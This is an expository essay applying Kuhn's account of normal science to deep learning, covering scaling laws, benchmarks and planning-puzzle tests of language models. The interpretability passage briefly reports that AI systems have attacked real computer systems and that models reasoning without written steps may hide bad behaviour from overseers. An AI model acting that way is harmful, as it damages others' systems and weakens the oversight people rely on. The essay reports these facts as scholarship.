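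Age, the subject of Planck's remark, made little difference. Bao and colleagues found no strong evidence that researchers' output or citations fell as they got older, and they mention a study of geology in which senior scientists accepted plate tectonics faster than their juniors. They also cite Pierre Azoulay and colleagues' finding that outsiders move into a field after one of its stars dies. In machine learning, newcomers may have had a similar opening while the stars were still alive and publishing. The evidence supports a milder principle than Planck's, that the people with the most invested in the old work are the slowest to leave it.

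### A paradigm for vision, or a shift within AI?

Kriegler's (2022) workshop paper *Paradigmatic Revolutions in Computer Vision* applies Kuhn's scheme to computer vision, where the switch to deep learning began. He observes that vision researchers were eager to accept deep networks, but concludes that these methods "cannot fully constitute a paradigm for computer vision".

The case for this conclusion is good if a paradigm is everything that a community shares. Deep learning gave vision researchers a way of building systems and a record of successes, but no agreed account of what seeing is or why the networks work as well as they do. The same networks also handle speech and text, so they can hardly define the problems of vision. This last point is the weakest, because Kuhn allowed several specialties to share a paradigm while each applied it to its own problems.

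Paul Rosenbloom comes from the symbolic side of AI, having worked with Allen Newell on Soar, a rule-based model of the mind. In *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings* (2026), he writes that the dispute between symbolic and connectionist researchers could have produced new disciplines. Instead, he argues, AI and cognitive science became more accepting of other approaches and went through "within-discipline paradigm shifts".

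The history of the conferences supports him on the first point. In 2013 LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR, a conference for deep learning. Kuhn's late work would suggest that it might become the home of a separate specialty, but Bao and colleagues found that the topics of ICML and NeurIPS grew steadily more like those of ICLR. The older conferences took in the new work, and the field did not split.

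It is less clear that AI became more accepting. The Gradient complains that it had become difficult to publish anything unrelated to neural networks. Rosenbloom also regards the symbolic school as the losing side, although it had not taken part in the 2012 contest. He now proposes to replace Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis with a hybrid version, in which symbols may carry numbers and need not combine into expressions or stand for anything. Both rules and networks then count as symbol systems. This reconciles the schools by giving up most of what Newell and Simon had claimed.

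Kriegler and Rosenbloom disagree less than they seem to, because one uses "paradigm" strictly and the other loosely. In Kuhn's narrow sense, computer vision had a revolution in 2012, because its researchers replaced one exemplar with another. But they had already been doing normal science with Fisher vectors, so the field had a paradigm before it switched to deep learning.

### The six questions

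1. *Is there a shared exemplar?* Vision researchers had one before 2012 and another one after it. The organisers' lists for 2013 and 2014 name the AlexNet paper as a key reference for at least ten entries. The convergence of the machine-learning conferences suggests that the new exemplar spread well beyond vision.

2. *Do researchers still argue over foundations?* They had disagreed about whether people must design a vision system by hand, and this had affected which papers a conference accepted. After 2012 most of them stopped arguing about it and trained networks. The later objections about energy, privacy and concentrated power concern what research should cost and whom it should serve.

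3. *Do the rivals share standards of success?* They shared the one that decided the contest. They did not agree on how much insight a system should provide, or on whether a method deserves credit for working with little data.

4. *Does the work consist of puzzles that people expect to have solutions?* It did on both sides of the switch. Before 2012 people looked for better ways to compress Fisher vectors so that a million pictures would fit in a computer's memory. Afterwards they looked for ways to add layers without adding too much computation, and almost halved the error between 2013 and 2014.

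5. *How do researchers treat failures?* The users of Fisher vectors put their own errors down to details of the measurements or the training. Many researchers had taken the disappointing networks of the 1980s as evidence that deep networks were too hard to train. Krizhevsky and his colleagues blamed a shortage of labelled data and computing power, and AlexNet bore them out.

6. *What became of the losing side?* Most of it converted, and some of it combined the two methods first. The Amsterdam team won the 2013 task of finding every object in a picture with hand-designed colour measurements, and used a network only to revise the scores. Hinton and LeCun, who had kept working on networks while these were out of favour, are the kind of minority that Lakatos expected to return. There may also be a Kuhn loss, since other types of model often do better when data are scarce, and The Gradient reports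 that AI courses often leave the older techniques out altogether.

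## Scaling laws and the daily work of deep learning

After 2012, researchers found that they could often improve a deep network by making it larger and training it on more data. In 2020 a group at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University measured how much these changes helped. They and others have since fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that let a laboratory predict how well a network will perform before training it. This looks like the patient measurement that Kuhn found in normal science. But researchers can make these predictions without being able to explain how the trained network works, and some of them doubt that such a field is a science.

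### Kaplan's power laws

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Its *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a tenth would have a loss of 2.30.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion weights. When there was enough text, the loss followed the formula

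*L*(*N*) = (*N*c/*N*)^*α*

where *N* is the number of weights (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions), *N*c is about 8.8 × 10¹³ and *α* is about 0.076. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. A small network and a large one both gain about 5 percent from doubling. Similar laws held for the amount of text and of computing power. The arrangement of the weights mattered much less. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

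Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of their extra computing power on larger networks. They recommended that a developer with ten times the computing power train a network about 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. The best-known networks of the next two years fit this advice. GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG ranged from 175 billion to 530 billion weights, but each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

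### The Chinchilla formula

A group at DeepMind concluded that these networks were too large for the amount of text they had seen. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

- *L* is the predicted loss at the end of training, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens.
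- *E* = 1.69 is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- *A* = 406.4 and *α* = 0.34 determine how much loss comes from the network's limited size.
- *B* = 410.7 and *β* = 0.28 determine how much comes from the limited amount of text.

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, with 280 billion weights. Raising 280 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 7,800, and 406.4 divided by 7,800 is 0.052. Doing the same for the text, and for a network a quarter of the size, gives these predictions:

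| Network | Weights | Tokens | Loss from size | Loss from text | Total with *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, or 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, and the group treated the two budgets as equal. Chinchilla, the smaller network, loses a little by its size but gains more from the extra text. The small difference in loss corresponds to a rise in the typical probability of the right token from about 13.6 to 14.4 percent.

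The group then trained Chinchilla, which predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 collections they tested. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5 percent, more than seven points above Gopher. It did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics, where it scored 32 percent to Gopher's 37. The formula predicts loss, and a lower loss usually but not always brings better answers.

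Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan to the learning rate, the size of the steps in which training changes the weights. Training works best if the steps shrink gradually until the end. Kaplan's group had used one schedule, set for 130 billion tokens, and treated measurements taken partway through, while the steps were still large, as the results of shorter runs. Those results were worse than they would have been with schedules matched to the shorter runs, which distorted the estimated trade-off between model size and the amount of training text. Hoffmann's group corrected the procedure and kept the power laws, much as Clairaut had kept Newton's law of gravity.

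### Kuhn's three kinds of problem

Kuhn's normal scientists find significant facts, match facts to theory and articulate the theory. Research on scaling laws includes all three.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) sought to establish facts in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They checked DeepMind's constants by recovering data on about 240 training runs from a graph in DeepMind's paper, working out each run's loss from the colour of its dot.

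| Constant | Published in 2022 | Re-estimated in 2024 (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| *A* | 406 | 482 (125) |
| *α* | 0.34 | 0.35 (0.02) |
| *B* | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| *β* | 0.28 | 0.37 (0.02) |

The published values were off for two reasons. DeepMind's paper rounded *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the loss from text by about 13 percent in a typical run. The fitting program also stopped too early because it averaged the errors of the runs instead of adding them up, as one of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed. The early stop explains why the paper's margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. With the new constants, the formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's predicted loss is still lower, but by less than half as much as before. The original fit also implied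 that developers should use about 70 tokens for every weight, which conflicted with the ratio of 20 that Chinchilla had used and DeepMind's other two methods supported. The new fit gives about 20.

Kuhn classed Cavendish's measurement of the gravitational constant as articulating the theory, because the constant is the same for all matter. Kaplan and colleagues say that some of the constants in their scaling laws have no fundamental meaning, because their values depend on how one divides text into tokens. These constants are more like the boiling points of particular liquids, which Kuhn counted as significant facts.

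A test by Hoffmann and colleagues with a budget of 10²¹ operations is a better example of matching facts to theory than the comparison of Gopher and Chinchilla, because Chinchilla also had a better training procedure. The best network size for this budget was 4.68 billion weights according to Kaplan's law and 2.86 billion according to DeepMind's analysis. The group trained one network close to each size, with the same proportions and settings, and the smaller one did better. Like Atwood's machine, the experiment was designed only to compare a prediction with a measurement.

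Researchers are still revising the form of the law. Kaplan's combined formula puts the terms for size and text inside one bracket, so the benefit of more text depends on the size of the network, whereas Chinchilla's adds them separately. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with a link between size and text like Kaplan's. On one full set of training runs, its formula cut Chinchilla's error by almost half within the range of the data and by two-thirds for larger networks, but hardly improved the most distant predictions. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fixes the exponents in advance, so that one part of the loss falls with the cube root of the amount of text and others with the network's width and depth. It then fits the remaining constants to 245 points reconstructed from the Chinchilla experiments.

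### Scaling after training

Few developers still aim for 20 tokens per weight. Hoffmann and colleagues were looking for the lowest loss achievable with a fixed training budget. But a company that answers millions of questions a day also pays every time the network runs, so developers now train smaller networks, which cost less to run, on far more text per weight.

Researchers have also fitted scaling curves to new quantities. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) measured the gains in experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Success rates followed an S-shaped curve that levelled off at a ceiling, unlike the steady power law for loss. Some choices of method raised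 the ceiling, while others only helped a model reach it sooner. A curve fitted to the early part of a run of 100,000 processor-hours correctly predicted its final success rate.

A model can also use more computation when it answers. It can make several attempts and take the most common result. If each attempt at a yes-or-no question is right 60 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, a majority of three is right 65 percent of the time and a majority of five 68 percent. The model can also write out a longer chain of reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it reported that the model's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose steadily each time the company multiplied the computation used for either reinforcement learning or longer answers.

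These researchers all copied the same solved problem. They measured small or short runs, fitted a curve and used it to plan a large run. Details of the method have spread too. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the common practice of starting the search for constants from DeepMind's grid of 4,500 combinations, and extends the procedure to formulas with any number of inputs. Huygens used Galileo's pendulum in a similar way.

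### The charge of alchemy

In December 2017, at the NeurIPS conference, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award for a paper they had written ten years earlier. Rahimi used the acceptance speech to say that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists had made real advances in metallurgy and glassmaking, he said, but they had also believed that they could turn other metals into gold. He thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service and not for systems used in health care. One of his examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Almost everyone used it because it made training faster, and they repeated an explanation that nobody had properly tested. (In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested it and found that it had little to do with the method's success.)

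Yann LeCun replied on Facebook that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He pointed out that engineers had built telescopes before there was a theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. He added that researchers had once dropped working neural networks partly because the theory behind them was weak, and he feared that Rahimi's attitude could lead to the same mistake.

LeCun's examples show that a method can be useful before anyone has a theory of it, but Rahimi was asking for simple experiments that would show why a method works, not for people to stop using networks. Scaling laws met part of that demand three years later, because researchers can use them to predict how well a network will perform, although the laws do not explain why.

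Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind develops this distinction in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which separates conceptual rigour (clear terms), epistemic rigour (established knowledge) and operational rigour (systems that meet a tested standard). Operational rigour rests on a theory of flight in aeronautics, whereas in deep learning it takes the place of a theory, because developers can measure a system, train it to score better and measure it again without knowing how it works. Nguyen counts scaling laws among the few results in the field that extend reliably beyond the cases already studied.

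He rejects the charge that deep learning is alchemy simply because its theory is incomplete, since medicine and neuroscience also have incomplete theories and nobody calls them alchemy. But he thinks deep learning is worse off than these fields. A biologist can usually tell whether a question is about molecules, cells or whole animals, while a deep learning researcher often cannot tell whether a network's behaviour comes from single units, the interaction of layers, the training procedure or the data.

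Nguyen credits symbolic AI with strong epistemic rigour, since anyone could trace its operations, though this is less true of a program as large as XCON than of a single rule. His case is stronger for statistical learning, because its models were simple enough for mathematicians to prove how well they would do on new examples.

### Does normal science need a theory?

If normal science requires a theory of why its methods work, deep learning does not qualify. Kuhn refers explicitly to theory in two of his three kinds of problem. A result also seems to become an anomaly only if a theory led people to expect something else. Nguyen notes that no theory predicts when a network will stay reliable on material unlike its training data, so nobody has a theoretical reason to be surprised when it fails there.

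Researchers disagree about how much theory they already have. In the interviews in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson said that most of the supposed mysteries of deep learning had ordinary explanations, and that few researchers would agree on what "a theory of deep learning" meant. Zachary Lipton thought theory had not yet caught up with the practice of 2014, but he added that the older methods had been no better understood, because their success depended on hand-designed features that nobody could explain either.

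The requirement is too strict for Kuhn's own examples. He allowed that taxonomy could be a science with few general laws. Preetum Nakkiran, in the same collection, mentions Boyle's law, which related the pressure and volume of a gas long before anyone could derive it and was only approximate. The scaling laws are in much the same position.

On the opposite view, exemplars and puzzles are enough. Kuhn's 1962 book supports this view by saying that scientists can agree on a paradigm without agreeing on how to interpret it. But cooks and alchemists also copy successful recipes. Kuhn faced a similar difficulty in a 1970 essay explaining why astrology was not a science. Astrologers had reasonable excuses for their failed predictions, such as not knowing the exact moment of a birth. But a failed prediction gave them no puzzle to solve, whereas an astronomer whose prediction failed could check the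 measurements or adjust an orbit.

Scaling research passes this test. The conflict between Kaplan's advice and DeepMind's led to a discovery about learning rates, and the odd figure of 70 tokens per parameter led researchers to find a fault in a fitting program. Other work in deep learning passes less clearly. When a model gives a bad answer and its developers add examples until the answer improves, they may learn nothing that would help with the next failure. So deep learning can be a normal science without a theory of intelligence, but only in the parts where researchers get new problems to solve from failures.

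Mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers take trained networks apart and try to find out what the pieces do, is the most direct attempt to supply the missing understanding. Anthropic's team long aimed at a full account of the mechanisms. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

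Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change of plan. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may become less able to catch bad behaviour by reading what a model writes. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems, and investigators want to know why. In Kuhn's account, scientists may leave a hard problem to a later generation, and it is engineers who respond to urgent outside needs. The change did not interrupt anyone training networks, which suggests that their work had never depended on a full explanation.

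### The argument about narrowness

Kuhn thought that normal science had to be narrow. Scientists who trust a paradigm study a small range of problems in detail they would otherwise never attempt, which is also how they find anomalies. Complaints that deep learning has become narrow are therefore evidence that it is a normal science, unless the narrowness has some other cause.

Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, describe two waves of unification. Around 2015, deep learning pushed other methods to the margins of research on vision and language. Then transformers, originally designed for translation, replaced most other kinds of network. Vision and language researchers could now read each other's papers without special training.

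Unification is valuable in physics because different things turn out to consist of the same particles and obey the same forces. Fishman and Hancox-Li ask whether anything similar holds in AI, for instance because networks and brains share a structure. They consider six features that a psychologist proposed in 1998 as the minimum for a biologically inspired network, and find that ordinary networks had two of them then and have hardly moved closer since. Transformers had no biological inspiration, yet they displaced convolutional networks, which did. They conclude that researchers unified their tools because the tools worked, and that this is no evidence of a common subject matter. This is a good argument against treating the transformer as a discovery about intelligence, but not against treating it as an exemplar, which only has to help people solve the next problem.

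The narrowness may also come from how the field measures progress. Campolo (2025) writes in *State-of-the-Art* that conflict has been the norm in AI, and that benchmarks pacify it by setting theoretical disputes aside. He calls this "normalizing research" to stress that somebody has to keep doing it. He draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who showed that US Army engineers adopted cost-benefit analysis because politicians distrusted them, not because engineers naturally like numbers. Speech researchers adopted benchmarks under similar pressure and, according to Mark Liberman, came to find the constant scoring addictive.

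Campolo accepts that a benchmark sets up puzzle-solving of Kuhn's kind, but in his account researchers stop arguing about fundamentals for a different reason. Franklin's rivals stopped because his theory had won them over, whereas people who compete on a benchmark can keep their old disagreements but have no occasion to raise them. The scores also cannot explain why everyone chose that benchmark.

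Two position papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning asked for a change. In *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) call benchmarks "normal science with the friction removed". Benchmarks make it easy to prove a slight improvement to the leading method, but someone with a different approach has to invent it and also match the scores of a method that others have tuned for years. Lotfi and colleagues borrow the biological term *exaptation*, which describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another, as jaw bones became ear bones. Graphics chips were similarly repurposed for neural networks. Ideas can be reused in this way only if somebody keeps working on them while they look uncompetitive, so Lotfi and colleagues want separate venues and long-term funding for such work.

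Their evidence is mixed. They cite an analysis that found AI research concentrating on fewer themes, which supports them. They also cite a study of 41 million papers, but by their own description it found narrower themes among scientists who use AI tools, not within AI research itself. Their historical cases are all ideas that eventually succeeded, and nobody has counted the ideas that people pursued for decades without success. One case counts against them. The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, which pit one network against another to produce realistic images, did not claim to beat existing methods, but the conference still accepted it.

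Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, proposes that papers should be judged by an idea about how networks behave. The idea must predict a visible pattern, and the experiment should look for that pattern but need not set a performance record. For example, mathematicians proved that in simple cases training keeps widening the gap between two classes even after every example is classified correctly. If this carries over to larger networks, the gap should keep growing after the training error reaches zero, and researchers who measured it found that it did.

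Diaz-Rodriguez lists Chinchilla, along with AlexNet, as an example of benchmark-driven engineering. But DeepMind's small test fits his proposal well. DeepMind started from an idea about model size and training text, derived a prediction that conflicted with Kaplan's, and checked it with two modest networks. The field's daily work already includes some of what he asks for, though DeepMind needed hundreds of training runs before it could run this test.

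### How fast the puzzles expire

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether a model could write software. Each task came from a real bug report from an open-source program, and a model passed if its change to the code satisfied a set of hidden tests. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after checking the tasks and removing impossible ones, and stopped using it eighteen months later, in February 2026. By comparison, the ImageNet contest ran from 2010 to 2017, and speech engineers have been counting word errors since the 1980s.

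OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark. Some of the hidden tests were faulty and could fail a correct solution. The programs were also public, so models had seen tasks or their solutions in training, a problem called contamination. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

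Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that nobody should publish a ranking without an audit trail that includes checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. Better audits would help with faulty tests, but not with the speed at which models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for the evaluation group METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Lotfi and colleagues cite a study of sixty language-model benchmarks in which near-maximum scores had become normal.

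A benchmark that everyone can solve has done its job, and people can write a harder one. A contaminated benchmark is more like a puzzle whose answers were available in advance. Faulty tasks are worse for Kuhn's comparison of normal science to puzzle-solving, since engineers working on SWE-bench Pro can expect only about seven in ten tasks to be fair puzzles. The Chinchilla experiments have lasted better, since researchers in 2024 and 2026 were still getting new results from training runs done in 2022.

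### The six questions

1. *Is there a shared exemplar?* Yes, and more people share it than ever before in AI. Researchers in vision, speech and language all adapt the transformer, and those who plan large training runs copy the procedure behind the scaling laws.

2. *Do researchers still argue over foundations?* They do, in award speeches, interviews and position papers. Most of them train networks the next day as they did the day before. The interpretability teams are an exception, because their view of what they could hope to explain changed what they worked on.

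3. *Do the rivals share standards of success?* They agree on how to measure loss, and Kaplan's and DeepMind's recommendations could therefore meet in a single experiment. There is no such agreement about explanation. Max Welling told Goldblum and colleagues that he could accept networks he did not understand if somebody certified them for a particular use, as he accepts aeroplanes, while Melanie Mitchell called understanding the mechanisms a central goal of any science.

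4. *Does the work consist of puzzles that people expect to have solutions?* Much of it does. Finding the best ratio of text to weights is a puzzle in Kuhn's full sense. Raising a score on a coding benchmark often is, but the puzzle may be faulty or may not last two years.

5. *How do researchers treat failures?* They look for a mistake in the details. They found one in Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, another in DeepMind's fitting program and many in the tests of SWE-bench. None of this made them doubt deep networks.

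6. *What became of the losing side?* Within deep learning, most users of older kinds of network moved to transformers. The theorists of statistical learning are still at work, but they lost something when the field moved on. Their models came with useful guarantees about performance on new examples, while Nguyen describes the guarantees for deep networks as loose. This is a partial Kuhn loss, since people are still trying to tighten them.

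## Puzzle and planning tests that language models failed

Large language models failed simple puzzles that symbolic programs had solved for decades. These failures looked more damaging to deep learning than a badly chosen learning-rate schedule, which does not discredit a whole approach. Some researchers concluded that the models could not really reason and that deep learning was near its limits, while others kept improving the models. Groups have run such tests on successive generations of models since 2022, so there is a good record of how followers of a dominant approach deal with its failures.

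### Blocksworld and its disguise

In Blocksworld, a hand rearranges blocks on a table. It can hold one block at a time, and can take a block only if nothing is on top of it. Its four actions are picking up a block from the table, putting one down, stacking one on another and unstacking it. The task has long been popular in planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading to a goal. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, gives language models the rules in English.

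Mystery Blocksworld is a version of Blocksworld with the same rules but disguised wording. "Object a craves object b" means that A is on B, and the four actions are called "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast". In an example from *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024), A starts on B and B on C, while C and D are on the table. Getting A onto D and C onto A takes six steps.

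| Plain version | Disguised version |
|---|---|
| Unstack A from B | Feast A B |
| Stack A on D | Overcome A D |
| Unstack B from C | Feast B C |
| Put down B | Succumb B |
| Pick up C | Attack C |
| Stack C on A | Overcome C A |

A classical planner, a symbolic program that searches for a sequence of actions, does equally well on the original and disguised versions of the block-stacking problem, because it uses only the problem's structure and treats every name as an arbitrary label. A program that relies on having read about stacking blocks should do much worse on the disguised version. This reasoning is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity argument, since a mind that works with structure should be able to solve both versions or neither.

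### From GPT-3 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), by Kambhampati's group, reports that GPT-3 and two other early models did poorly on the plain version, although no task had more than five blocks. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) then tested later models on 600 tasks in each version.

| System | Plain tasks solved, out of 600 | Disguised tasks solved, out of 600 |
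|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |
| Fast Downward (classical planner) | 600 | 600 |

GPT-4 still solved only 10 percent of the problems when the group told it how to translate the disguised words back into blocks, so unfamiliar vocabulary was not its only difficulty. Valmeekam and colleagues took such results as evidence that ordinary language models rely on approximate retrieval, producing something similar to their training text, and that this is not enough for planning.

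OpenAI's o1-preview did not fit that description. Within a week of its release, the group classed it as a new kind of system, a large reasoning model, and gave it harder tests. When they replaced the disguised words with random strings, it solved 37 percent of the tasks. It solved 24 percent of 110 plain tasks with 6 to 20 blocks. They also gave it 100 tasks with impossible goals, and it recognised 27 of them but wrote a full plan for 54. Running o1-preview on 100 tasks cost about $42, while Fast Downward ran on a personal computer, took about a quarter of a second per task and guaranteed correct answers.

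Later models did far better on much harder tasks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They didn't let the models use tools, checked every plan with a separate program and repeated the test with names replaced by random strings. A 2026 revision added Gemini 3.1 Pro.

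| System | Solved with ordinary names, out of 360 | Solved with random names, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa and Seipp reported that a language model had beaten Scorpion Maidu, a program they had helped to write. Scorpion Maidu had won a section of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

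Recalling similar tasks cannot explain most of Gemini's success on the tasks with random names. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified four of the eight kinds of task, including Blocksworld, and never identified the other four. With random names, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 for the kinds it identified and from 141 to 134 for the rest. Classical planners still use far less energy and remain well ahead at finding the shortest possible plan.

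### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, started the best-known dispute over such tests in June 2025. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, *n* discs are stacked in order of size on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move them all to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

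To move *n* discs in the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disc, and then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves needed, then *M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1. Since one disc takes 1 move, *n* discs take 2^*n* − 1. Five discs need 31 moves, eight need 255 and twenty need 1,048,575.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, solved the puzzle with five discs almost every time. Reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs, and with more discs their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning than for easier puzzles, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, but models still failed at about the same number of discs. They suggested that current approaches "may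 be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### The objections and the replies

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. One objection was that the token limit left too little room for long solutions. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token answer can hold the 4,095 moves of a 12-disc puzzle but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disc one. Most models failed before nine discs, however, so the limit itself cannot explain their failures. Lawsen's revised argument was that models cut long answers short before reaching the limit, and he quoted one that had stopped "to avoid making this too long".

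Shojaee and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that models usually made a mistake long before the end. With eight discs, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. If the answers had only been cut short, the moves before the cutoff would have been correct. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight discs.

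Lawsen was right about another of the puzzles, River Crossing. In it, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the Apple group had included such puzzles and marked models as failing them. The group removed the unsolvable puzzles and pointed out that models had already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but had trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The difficulty came from how few solutions there were rather than from their length.

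The two sides also disagreed about code. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that a teacher who asks students to solve an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method. This reply is somewhat persuasive, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorised. But a sensible person who had to produce 32,767 moves would also write a program. The experiments measured different abilities, so neither side could use its own results to refute the other.

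### Sudden collapse or small errors?

A model that makes each move correctly 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, has these chances of finishing without a mistake:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Accuracy appears to collapse even though the model is no worse at any single move, because every extra disc doubles the number of moves. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again reported collapse. Their main argument is that a sudden drop is a sign that models rely on shortcuts, since real reasoning should get worse gradually. The calculation behind this table, which they also give, undermines that argument because it produces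 a sudden drop for any solver that makes occasional mistakes. Their figures for collapse also include answers that a model did not finish within its budget.

A constant error rate is not the full explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves of the 10-disc puzzle but went wrong before move 50 with 12 discs. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that slight errors build up as a network processes a long, repetitive task, and that it writes a wrong token once their total passes a threshold. Their formula predicts accuracy from the length of the task *c*, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which the network could plausibly go wrong. When *q* = 2, it reduces to

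accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

With *r* = 0.00001, the predicted accuracy is almost 100 percent at a length of 100, 67 percent at 300 and 10 percent at 1,000. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It matched many of the results closely, deviated in some cases and failed completely in one case, which they traced to an additional effect. They also used the theory to write prompts that reduced the errors. This is puzzle-solving in Kuhn's sense, because they measured and reduced a kind of failure that others had taken as a judgment on the models' ability to reason.

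To avoid such errors, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a model make one move at a time and asked it repeatedly for each move until one answer was *k* votes ahead. If each vote is right 99 percent of the time and there is only one wrong alternative, the wrong move wins with probability 1/(99^*k* + 1). A lead of three votes gives about one error in a million moves, and a lead of four gives one in 96 million. Their system solved the 20-disc puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake, and it did not need a reasoning model. People had divided the task into steps beforehand, so the system had to carry out a plan but did not have to find one.

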